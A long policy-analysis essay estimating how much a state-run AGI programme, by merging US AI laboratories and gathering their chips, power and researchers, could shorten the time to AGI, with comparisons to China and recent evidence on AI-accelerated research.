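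Berg and Ho checked the result by projecting Nvidia's sales instead of starting from a budget. On that trend, American companies would own the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. Berg and Ho say these could deliver about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, though the assumptions of the first calculation give about 1.9 × 10²⁹, closer to the 2 × 10²⁹ in their summary. In this second version, private buyers have already paid for the chips, and the government speeds things up by gathering them into one project without adding any money.

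Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Power companies planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and Berg and Ho thought the government could concentrate enough of it in one place. Plants of more than 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build, but Berg and Ho expected government backing to make this much faster.

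The power figure now looks too low. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of capacity and the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, whereas Berg and Ho allowed less than 0.3. They seem to have assumed that a chip doing 40 per cent of its possible work draws only 40 per cent of its power, but a chip still draws substantial power while it waits for data. Even if new chips became 40 per cent more efficient in each of the following two years, as Berg and Ho assumed, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 15 gigawatts, more than all the gas plants planned for 2027 could supply.

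Berg and Ho also estimated that merging the companies' compute under one organisation, without any extra spending, would give the largest project 4 to 5 times as much compute as it would otherwise have. That increase would be equal to about a year of growth in the compute used in leading training runs, which Epoch AI estimates has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

They gave several reasons for caution. They had assumed ample money and political support, and electric power was the only physical limit they examined closely. A war over Taiwan might both prompt the government to start such a programme and cut off its supply of chips. A surge in orders would raise prices. Developers also usually work up to a much larger model through a series of smaller test runs, which take time however many chips are available.

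### What the companies have already delivered

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $359 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that by the end of October the four companies expected to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. That is about as much as the entire three-year budget in Berg and Ho's calculation, $732 billion. Fitzgerald thinks the companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

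Private spending on AI is between 0.8 and 3.5 per cent of US GDP, depending on what one counts. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) gives the lowest figure, counting only AI data centres and equipment in the United States in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives about 3 per cent for AI capital spending, including sites abroad. The economics newsletter Apricitas reaches 3.5 per cent by adding all investment in software, much of which has little to do with AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), points out that company accounts include spending unrelated to AI but can leave out data centres that the companies lease. Even the lowest figure equals the share of GDP that Berg and Ho assumed for their hypothetical programme.

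The companies have also bought the chips. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the total has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the sample used in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI supercomputers*. If the same share applies to all AI chips, the US total passed the equivalent of 27 million H100s around the middle of 2026, about 18 months before Berg and Ho's date.

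But no single project controls more than a fraction of these chips. OpenAI probably has the equivalent of about 7 million H100s by now, if its compute has quadrupled again this year as Epoch AI expected. The largest site, Colossus 2, belongs to SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) and has the equivalent of about 1.2 million, judging from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which compares it with a Chinese site.

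| | Berg and Ho's programme, end of 2027 | Companies, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $732 billion over three years | $720–740 billion in 2026 (four companies) |
| Chips in the United States (H100-equivalents) | 27 million | roughly 45–50 million sold |
| Chips available to one developer | 27 million | about 7 million |
| Chips at one site | up to 27 million | about 1.2 million |
| Largest training run | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (largest known) |

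The last row needs some care because companies have disclosed little about their models' training since early 2025. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, but some companies may have done much larger ones. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, Colossus 2 could carry out a run 16 times as large as Grok 4's in 100 days.

Companies may also have decided that enormous runs are not the best use of their chips. *Power & grid demand*, a website that republishes Epoch AI's data, lists GPT-5 with about a sixth of the training compute of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. In 2024 OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments rather than the final training of its models. A government that put all its compute into one giant run would overrule the people who know most about what such runs achieve.

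### How much is left for a state to add

More money would now make a small difference. A state that added $244 billion a year to the roughly $1 trillion of existing AI investment would raise the total by about a quarter. Computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year, so a quarter more capacity would equal about two months of growth, and only if manufacturers could make the additional chips.

Merging the leading developers would add more compute. At the end of 2025 the top five (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) together had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s, by Epoch AI's central estimates. That was 3.5 times what OpenAI had alone, a little less than Berg and Ho's figure of 4 to 5 times. If the compute in leading training runs grows four- or fivefold a year, a 3.5-fold gain equals nine to eleven months of growth. AGI would not necessarily arrive that much sooner, because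 research needs more than compute.

The merged project could free up more compute by no longer serving the public. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to run its products for around a billion users. If the other developers divide their chips similarly, shutting down all their products would roughly double the compute available for research. It would also end the sales that help pay for the next generation of chips, and anger many voters.

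Companies are already doing some of this merging. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had a fifth of the world's AI compute and kept growing a third faster than the industry, they would have about 80 per cent of it within five years. As the leading companies concentrate more compute, a government could gain less by merging them.

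The growth in AI companies' compute would eventually slow to that of the chip industry as a whole. For their compute to keep quadrupling every year after that, the world would have to more than double its AI investment annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. A programme on the scale of Apollo could not make up the difference, though the trillions of dollars that Aschenbrenner imagines might do so for a year or two.

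### Powers that companies lack

In autumn 2026 Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because suppliers were delivering data-centre capacity late. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). A company in this position needs priority with suppliers more than it needs money.

The US government could use the Defense Production Act, the law behind the DX rating, to put an AGI programme's orders for chips, transformers and turbines ahead of everyone else's. Officials used the act more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic. Berg and Ho say the government could also requisition existing power plants, but the act's original power to seize property lapsed in 1953. Officials would have to rely on its power to allocate supplies, or find another law.

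Priority could give a programme access to chips outside the leading laboratories. The five largest developers used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to recommending videos and advertisements, generating images or running smaller companies' models. All the working AI chips in the United States came to perhaps 5 to 7 times OpenAI's share, while merging the laboratories alone would give 3.5 times. But priority only moves chips between users, so each transfer would close or slow some other service.

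The US government also cannot order foreign factories to fill an American programme's orders first. High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly, is becoming a bottleneck as models grow, according to Soto and colleagues. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of it. Computer memory in general more than tripled in price in the year to early 2026, Apricitas reports, and the United States imports most of its AI hardware from Taiwan, Mexico and Malaysia. Washington could bargain with those governments for a larger share, and it has already exempted the imports from tariffs. But American companies already buy most of the world's AI chips, so even successful bargaining might not gain much.

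The International Energy Agency described similar limits in November 2026, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The agency cited slow grid connections and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Most packaging is done in Taiwan. A government could pay for packaging plants at home, but they would take years to build and might open too late for a programme with a deadline in 2028 or 2029.

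A state could do more about power and land. It could shorten its own environmental reviews, give a programme's sites priority for grid equipment, and build on federal land, where local planning rules generally do not apply. The option to use federal land has become more valuable. In November 2026 voters opposed data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Using federal land to get round such votes would be legal, but it would make the programme a target for the people who campaigned against data centres.

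A government has less room to speed up construction itself. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and xAI built its first Colossus cluster in just over four months. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A government would save the most time where a finished building is waiting for a grid connection.

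Public money would matter much more if private money ran out. Over the year to September 2026, the four large companies had $62 billion left after paying for operations and investment, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than they brought in during the latest quarter. Google's parent company lost about $500 billion in market value in one day after its October results. In August, Epoch AI had concluded from a study of Anthropic that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth. If investors did withdraw, a state could keep construction going, and this would save a lot of time because private companies alone would be building far less.

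### What a takeover would cost

Security is one of the main arguments for a takeover, but securing the project could use up much of the time that a merger gains. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) draw on more than 100 interviews with people in laboratories, data-centre companies, intelligence and the military. They conclude that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, and that existing data centres contain Chinese-made parts that an adversary could use for surveillance or sabotage. They therefore think a national project needs a new data centre designed for security from the start.

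The merger Berg and Ho describe would gain a year by using the companies' existing chips. A government that followed Harris and Harris's advice and moved all its work to a new site might wait almost two years for the site to be ready, and longer if it replaced the Chinese-made parts. It could run the old sites in the meantime, but its most valuable secrets would then stay in places it considered unsafe. Harris and Harris acknowledge that their remedies involve hard trade-offs, and many of their claims rest on anonymous interviews that outsiders cannot check.

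They also report that a large fraction of researchers in the leading American laboratories are Chinese nationals. The United States normally grants security clearances only to its own citizens, so a secret programme would have to exclude these researchers or make a very large exception. If it lost a third of its research staff, research would go about 18 per cent more slowly, with λ at 0.5, the middle value from the earlier worked example. The loss would be greater if the departing researchers were unusually able, or if some of them went to work for a Chinese rival. The Manhattan Project instead risked espionage by relying on refugee scientists, one of whom, Klaus Fuchs, was a spy.

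Other researchers might leave by choice. Many hold shares that a takeover could make worthless, and some would refuse to work in secret or for the military. They can also act together. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. A government could bar rival laboratories from hiring researchers who leave, but it could not make them work hard on its research. It could reduce departures by leaving researchers on company contracts at their existing pay, as the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development did with universities.

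The combined chips would not work as one machine either. Google DeepMind trains its models on Google's own processors, and Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's as well as Nvidia's. Engineers would need to rewrite and retest a lot of software before one model could train on all of them, and the chips are in many places. If the programme had used only the laboratories that rely mainly on Nvidia (OpenAI, Meta and xAI), it would have had 1.9 times OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. The other chips could still run experiments or serve customers, but the gain for a single large training run would be closer to a doubling than to the 4 or 5 times in the original estimate.

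A merger would also replace several technical approaches with one. Anthropic ended 2025 with only about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute, yet by November 2026 its Fable 5.2 was one of the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index. An official who had merged the laboratories a year earlier might reasonably have put the one with the most chips in charge. When several companies compete, the field moves at the pace of the best-run company, and nobody has to pick that company in advance. A state could in principle keep rival methods going inside a single programme, as General Groves did, but it would have to resist the temptation to save money by closing the teams that seemed to be behind.

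Investors who expected the state to take over AI companies, or to cap their profits, would stop paying for new data centres. If that reduced a trillion dollars of annual investment by a quarter, it would cancel out a public budget on the scale of Apollo. A secret project that sold nothing would also have to use taxes to replace the revenue that AI companies earn from customers. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and by the third quarter the company was spending almost $40 billion a year on compute.

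### Merging the laboratories or controlling them by degrees

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought finds it unclear whether merging Western projects would increase the American lead. Combining all Western compute should speed up American progress, but a single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer independent teams would probably produce fewer new ideas. China might also respond by merging its own laboratories, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan.

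The Forethought paper concludes that centralisation is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate so much power in one project closely tied to the government. It gives this conclusion with little confidence, and argues that nobody should be very confident that a merger would be good. The paper does not estimate how much a merger would speed up development or how much bureaucracy would slow it down, so readers cannot tell which effect is larger.

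A merger increases compute once, while bureaucracy slows research in every month that follows. If the merger saved ten months but research then ran a quarter slower, the programme would lose its whole gain after 40 months. A government that cared only about speed should therefore merge the laboratories late, when the goal is close, although it would then have little time to sort out incompatible software and get the staff security clearances.

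Aschenbrenner would object that the comparison is wrong because, if private laboratories cannot protect their models, the alternative to one American project is that China copies whatever they produce. Forethought answers that the government could require or provide strong security for several companies. It accepts that a single project might be harder to steal from, but expects that it would also attract more determined thieves. A government could also merge only the training of the largest models and let many companies adapt them and compete for customers. That would keep some of the benefits of competition, though the rules protecting it would last only as long as the government was willing to keep them.

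All of this assumes a deliberate takeover, but the state could instead gain control gradually, through "soft nationalisation". It might begin by asking for reports on large training runs and placing officials inside the laboratories. Later it could require permission for the largest runs, appoint directors or award contracts that only certain companies can fulfil. Advocates argue that this is more likely than a new Manhattan Project because the companies are among the most valuable in the world, their AI research is closely tied to the rest of their business, and a forced sale would lead to years of litigation. The government could meet most of its security concerns without taking the companies over.

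American policy up to December 2026, which included talk of buying shares and a voluntary accord, fits this forecast better than Aschenbrenner's. A sudden crisis could still change that. Governments have taken drastic steps within weeks during wars and financial collapses, and a demonstration of an extremely dangerous AI system might lead them to do so again.

Gradual control has a more basic weakness for a government that wants speed. It leaves the chips divided among rival companies, so the government misses the main benefit of a merger, while each new inspection or permit adds some delay. Measures that remove an obstacle, such as faster permits or guaranteed purchases, are the exceptions. They require no control over the companies' research and would probably be the cheapest way to bring AGI forward.

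### What China could do

A Chinese programme, by contrast, would have plenty of electricity but too few chips. China had about 15 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's 2025 sample of AI supercomputers. If that share held for all working AI chips, the country had the equivalent of roughly 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. Merging every Chinese company's chips would then have produced a project slightly larger than OpenAI was at the time, and much smaller than OpenAI is now.

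Even that would be difficult, because the chips are widely scattered. China's "East Data, West Compute" programme encourages companies to build data centres in western provinces, where power and land are cheap. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that by 2023, a year after the programme began, China had 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres. Central direction has been good at getting data centres built, but it has not yet concentrated the best chips in one of them.

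Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, runs a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7 per cent as many as Colossus 2, and will reach 141,000 in early 2028. The site needs 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, about twice as much as OpenAI's data centres. China has enough power to run such inefficient chips, but that does not help it make more of them.

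Manufacturing is the harder problem. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory in 2026. That ratio should fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories expand, but Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory should grow from almost 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two puts Nvidia's total output of computing power at about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

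A state could do more about software. Programs for Chinese chips are unreliable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, so developers prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them. Beijing could order the leading laboratories to use Huawei's chips and share their improvements, which would slow them down at first but might produce a better system within a few years. Some companies are already trying to train on Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a report by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 of them.

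Over the next two years, a Chinese programme's compute may depend more on decisions in Washington than in Beijing. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the shipment would equal about half the computing power that the five leading American developers had at the end of 2025. A central programme could assign all of the chips to one laboratory instead of letting the market spread them among many.

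A contributor to the online discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030. By then China might have mastered extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that the most advanced chip factories use to print circuits, just as American companies run short of electricity. This is speculative, since no Chinese company yet makes chips that way in quantity. But lithography suits a crash programme better than most of the remaining problems in AI, because it is a well-defined engineering problem that other manufacturers have already solved, and China's government can pay for it over many years without needing a profit.

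## How much time a programme could save on the way to AGI

Merging the five leading American developers would have given one project about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Whether that brings AGI much closer depends on what is limiting the research. The hydrogen bomb programme lost more than a year because it lacked one idea, and Bethe thought that extra staff could not have helped. If AGI also depends on a missing idea, a programme that mainly buys or gathers chips will save little time. It could save a lot if developers already know roughly what to do and lack only the compute.

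### Is an essential idea missing?

OpenAI is planning on the assumption that scaling up and steadily improving known methods will be enough. In September 2026 the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company is unlikely to set a date 18 months ahead for something it thinks needs an unknown discovery, though such dates also help to attract investors.

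Others disagree. According to the news site The Decoder, a growing number of AI researchers see language models as a dead end and want new basic designs for AI systems.

Data from inside the companies give the doubters some support. The usual measure of AI progress is the length of task a model can complete, based on the time a person would need. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on benchmark scores with records of real work at OpenAI and Google. The benchmark method implied that by 1 September the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability. That was 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's records and 177 times the figure of about 9 minutes from Google's.

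The gap could mean that models need much more practice on messy real work, which a well-funded programme could pay for. It could also mean that they need a way of learning that nobody has invented yet. Naam's comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, and part of the gap may exist because some of the tasks that employees give to AI are impossible.

Events since 2020 do not fit either view neatly. When Levin and Maas wrote that something basic was probably still missing, OpenAI had not yet developed its reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before answering. Reasoning was an important new idea, but it came from a company that was already scaling up language models, and it worked by giving those models more compute. So far AI has advanced through a fairly steady supply of such ideas, and no single gap has stopped everyone for years. That record is encouraging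 for a crash programme, but it would look the same if a gap the field could not cross still lay ahead.

### How better methods depend on compute

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much more compute an old method would need to match a new one. By this measure, AI methods have improved very quickly. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that much of the improvement may have come from growth in compute rather than a long series of discoveries.

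Their explanation is that some methods help large models more than small ones. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for a small model but cuts it to a tenth for a model a thousand times larger. A company that adopts the method and then builds the larger model will appear to have made a further fivefold improvement in its algorithms, even though nobody has discovered anything since.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two changes of this kind could account for most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from an older type of network, which read text one word at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text used to train it. Their estimate extrapolates from smaller experiments to the largest models, and it doesn't cover reasoning models, which appeared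 later.

If this is right, a government that buys more chips also gets some algorithmic progress without finding new ideas. But a crash programme in 2016, before the transformer was invented, would have spent its money scaling up older networks and gained much less.

Developers also need compute to find out which new ideas work. They normally try an idea on a small model, then on larger ones, because a change that helps at one size may do nothing at another. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" for its research and thinks compute may become more important as AI removes other bottlenecks.

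### Can compute replace researchers?

A laboratory with few chips can try to compensate by choosing its experiments more carefully, while one with few researchers can test many mediocre ideas. Whether a programme can speed up AGI with more chips alone depends on how well these strategies work.

Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute and companies respond by using 2 per cent more compute per researcher, σ is 2. The standard formula for research effort is

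F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is the compute available for research, L is the number of researchers and γ (gamma) is the weight given to compute. F then takes the place of the number of researchers in the idea production function. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, the scarce input sets a ceiling.

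The table shows how much research effort rises if either compute or the number of researchers grows while the other stays the same, assuming that the two start with equal weight.

| σ | Ten times as much of one input | A hundred times as much of one input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | no gain |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times |

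Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. Comparing the two changes gave a σ of 2.58, which would make compute an excellent substitute for people.

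But the companies' models also grew, so a realistic experiment came to need much more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, counting how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. By this measure, experiments had become more expensive relative to researchers, yet companies kept paying for them. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that compute and researchers cannot replace each other at all.

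Neither figure is reliable. Both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess some of the wages and chip prices. They also lacked data on research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training its main models. This assumption keeps the number of full-sized experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful, since OpenAI used most of its R&D compute in 2024 for experiments.

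Even so, the second estimate suggests that a programme would have to choose between training a bigger model and speeding up the search for better methods. If a merged project had 3.5 times as much compute and used it to train a model 3.5 times as large, it could run no more experiments at that scale than before. It would get one bigger model sooner, but would not find better methods any faster. To find them faster, it would have to forgo the giant training run that politicians would probably want to announce.

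### Steps that more chips cannot shorten

Training is partly serial, because a model improves through a long sequence of small adjustments, each starting from the result of the last. Extra chips let developers use more examples for each adjustment, but beyond a certain point more examples add little.

The smaller test runs before a large training run also take time. Berg and Ho suggest that these "derisking runs" help explain why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected. If a laboratory needs three month-long test runs and then a 100-day final run, the work will take at least six months, however many chips it has.

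Managers could overlap some of these stages, as General Groves did when he ordered factories before the experiments were finished. They could start a final run while tests were still going, at the risk of throwing away a few months' work on their most expensive machines. That risk is greatest when each model is much larger than the one before, which is what a crash programme would attempt.

### When AI does the research

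All of this changes as AI takes over research tasks. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices. The company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked. Until June, they had done less than people. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that top researchers were using up to $23,000 worth a day by November, when OpenAI published a follow-up report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

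The agents are much better at some tasks than others. According to OpenAI figures that Udinmwen quotes, they complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed at 79 per cent of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but fail at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

Since agents run on chips, a government that buys chips now also buys research labour. It avoids some of the rise in pay that Goolsbee found, and does not need to wait for universities to train anyone. A simple model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives a sense of how much this matters. It makes the speed of software progress proportional to

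labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With the same staff and 3.5 times the compute, software would improve about 1.8 times as fast. If AI did all the work, that compute could provide 3.5 times as much labour and 3.5 times as many experiments, and software would improve 3.5 times as fast. The gain would be smaller in practice because the extra AI researchers would often duplicate one another's work.

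People would also remain a bottleneck as long as some tasks could only be done by them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between more efficient AI, which provides more AI labour per chip, and more capable AI, which reduces the share of tasks that need a person. A programme can increase AI labour by adding chips, but it has to improve the models to reduce the human share. METR's Thomas Kwa points out that if researchers spend half their time on something other than code, and cannot do less of it, even instant coding will only double their output.

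OpenAI shows some sign of such a limit. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's November charts seem to show it levelling off. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), by an anonymous forum contributor, points out that researchers' use of coding agents had grown about tenfold since July. The researchers may have run short of compute, or of ideas worth testing. They may also have been running larger experiments, which a simple count would miss.

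#### The evidence from Anthropic

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models.

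If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better methods and larger training runs. If training runs are growing at the usual rate, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding methods takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and compute for experiments has also grown no faster than usual, labour must have risen by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra puts the current increase in labour at perhaps ten times, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate 12 times.

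Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, challenges the assumption about experiments. A company whose researchers have more ideas to test has good reason to give them more chips. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but research compute is a different quantity. Once Tadepalli allows for an increase in research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

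Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also reported no obvious bottleneck to the acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. This is some of the most important information a government could ask for. If Tadepalli is right, chips already account for much of the acceleration, and a merger would gain more than METR's account suggests.

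#### Could the acceleration feed on itself?

Better methods let the same chips run more AI researchers, who may then find still better methods. Whitfill and Wu show that whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends largely on σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. If labour can replace compute, progress will accelerate without new chips as long as λ, the return on extra research effort, is greater than β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. They report that Erdil and colleagues found this possible, though the evidence was mixed. If labour cannot replace compute, the AI researchers will soon have more ideas than they can test, and the supply of chips will again limit progress.

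A crash programme could save the most time if chips limit the pace of progress. If AI can speed up its own development through software improvements alone, private companies could go from automated research to AGI in months, leaving a programme little time to save.

### How soon AGI may arrive without a programme

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario in 2025, revised its forecasts sharply after METR's assessment. The main milestone in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is a "superhuman AI researcher", reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that before 2028 AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks, which is a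 stricter condition than AGI.

They arrived at these dates by several methods:

| Method | Predicted date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Adjusting the group's existing model to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
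| Extending researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, since most of them use data from Anthropic. The group's earlier model also failed badly. Less than three months before, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 per cent chance of the acceleration that the forecasters now think is happening. They have not worked out what was wrong with it.

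The same group has tended to expect progress too soon. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, and later raised that estimate to about 75 per cent. Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google suggest that the new forecasts could also be too early, although Anthropic may be ahead of both companies. A government planning a programme in December 2026 would have to allow both for AGI arriving within a year or two and for it taking ten years.

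### A worked estimate

Suppose that compute limits progress for half of the remaining time to AGI, and that a programme doubles the pace of that half. The other half goes to steps that more chips cannot shorten, such as staged tests and decisions that people still have to make. Suppose also that setting up the programme takes a year. These numbers are assumptions, chosen to be simple and not wildly implausible.

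If AGI is three years off and the companies work normally during the set-up year, two years of work remain when the programme starts. The compute-limited half of that takes six months instead of a year, so AGI arrives six months early. If the merger is so disruptive that the companies make no progress during the set-up year, three years of work remain when the programme starts. That work takes two years and three months, so AGI arrives three months later than it would have without the programme.

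| AGI without the programme | Set-up causes no disruption | Set-up year yields no progress |
|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | no time saved | 9 months late |
| In 2 years | 3 months saved | 6 months late |
| In 3 years | 6 months saved | 3 months late |
| In 5 years | 1 year saved | 3 months saved |
| In 10 years | 2.25 years saved | 1.5 years saved |

In general, let T be the time to AGI without the programme, s the length of the set-up and d the share of normal progress lost during it. Let c be the share of the work that compute limits, and m the factor by which the programme speeds up that share. The time saved is

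g(T − s) − d · s(1 − g), where g = c(1 − 1/m)

In the three-year case, the saving depends most on how much the programme disrupts research while it is being organised. Disruption can turn a gain of six months into a loss of three, and a programme that lost two-thirds of a normal year's progress would save no time. The other inputs matter less. Raising the compute-limited share of the work from 50 to 80 per cent increases the saving from 6 months to almost 10. If the share stays at 50 per cent, quadrupling the pace of that half instead of doubling it increases the saving to 9 months, and even unlimited chips could not save more than a year. Shortening the set-up to six months adds only six weeks to the saving.

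A merger is unlikely to stop research completely. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the computing power used for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in a week. Researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, and the total hardly changed. But they kept the same offices, managers and software. A merger that moved them to a secure site and made them wait for clearances would be much harder to work around.

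The assumption that the compute-limited work would go twice as fast is also optimistic. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a model in which a laboratory needs four times as much compute to do research twice as fast. A merger would provide 3.5 times as much in total, but less for any single AI model because the companies use different kinds of chips.

### If private compute keeps growing

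The estimate gives every year of research equal weight, but the companies' compute is growing so quickly that most of the work may happen near the end. Suppose that compute quadruples every year and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so that research speed doubles every year. Over three years, the companies would then do one-seventh of the work in the first year, two-sevenths in the second and four-sevenths in the third.

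Losing the first year's research would therefore delay AGI by only about two months, provided the companies kept installing chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* makes the same point in terms of compute. In its scenario, a laboratory that starts a year late can follow the same path with an eighth of its compute, whereas one that started on time would have needed half.

In this faster-growing world, a programme that gave one project 3.5 times the compute from the second year onwards would save about seven months of the three years, or almost six if it lost the whole set-up year. Both results are better for the programme than the simple estimate, but they depend on investors continuing to pay for chips during a takeover and on the final stage having no long serial steps.

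For a goal ten years away, growth instead reduces the time the same programme would save, from 2.25 years to about 11 months, because the companies would take about that long to reach 3.5 times the compute by themselves. But compute cannot plausibly quadruple every year for a decade, since that would multiply it a millionfold. Once growth slowed, the companies would take longer to increase their compute 3.5 times, so the programme would probably save somewhere between 11 months and 2.25 years.

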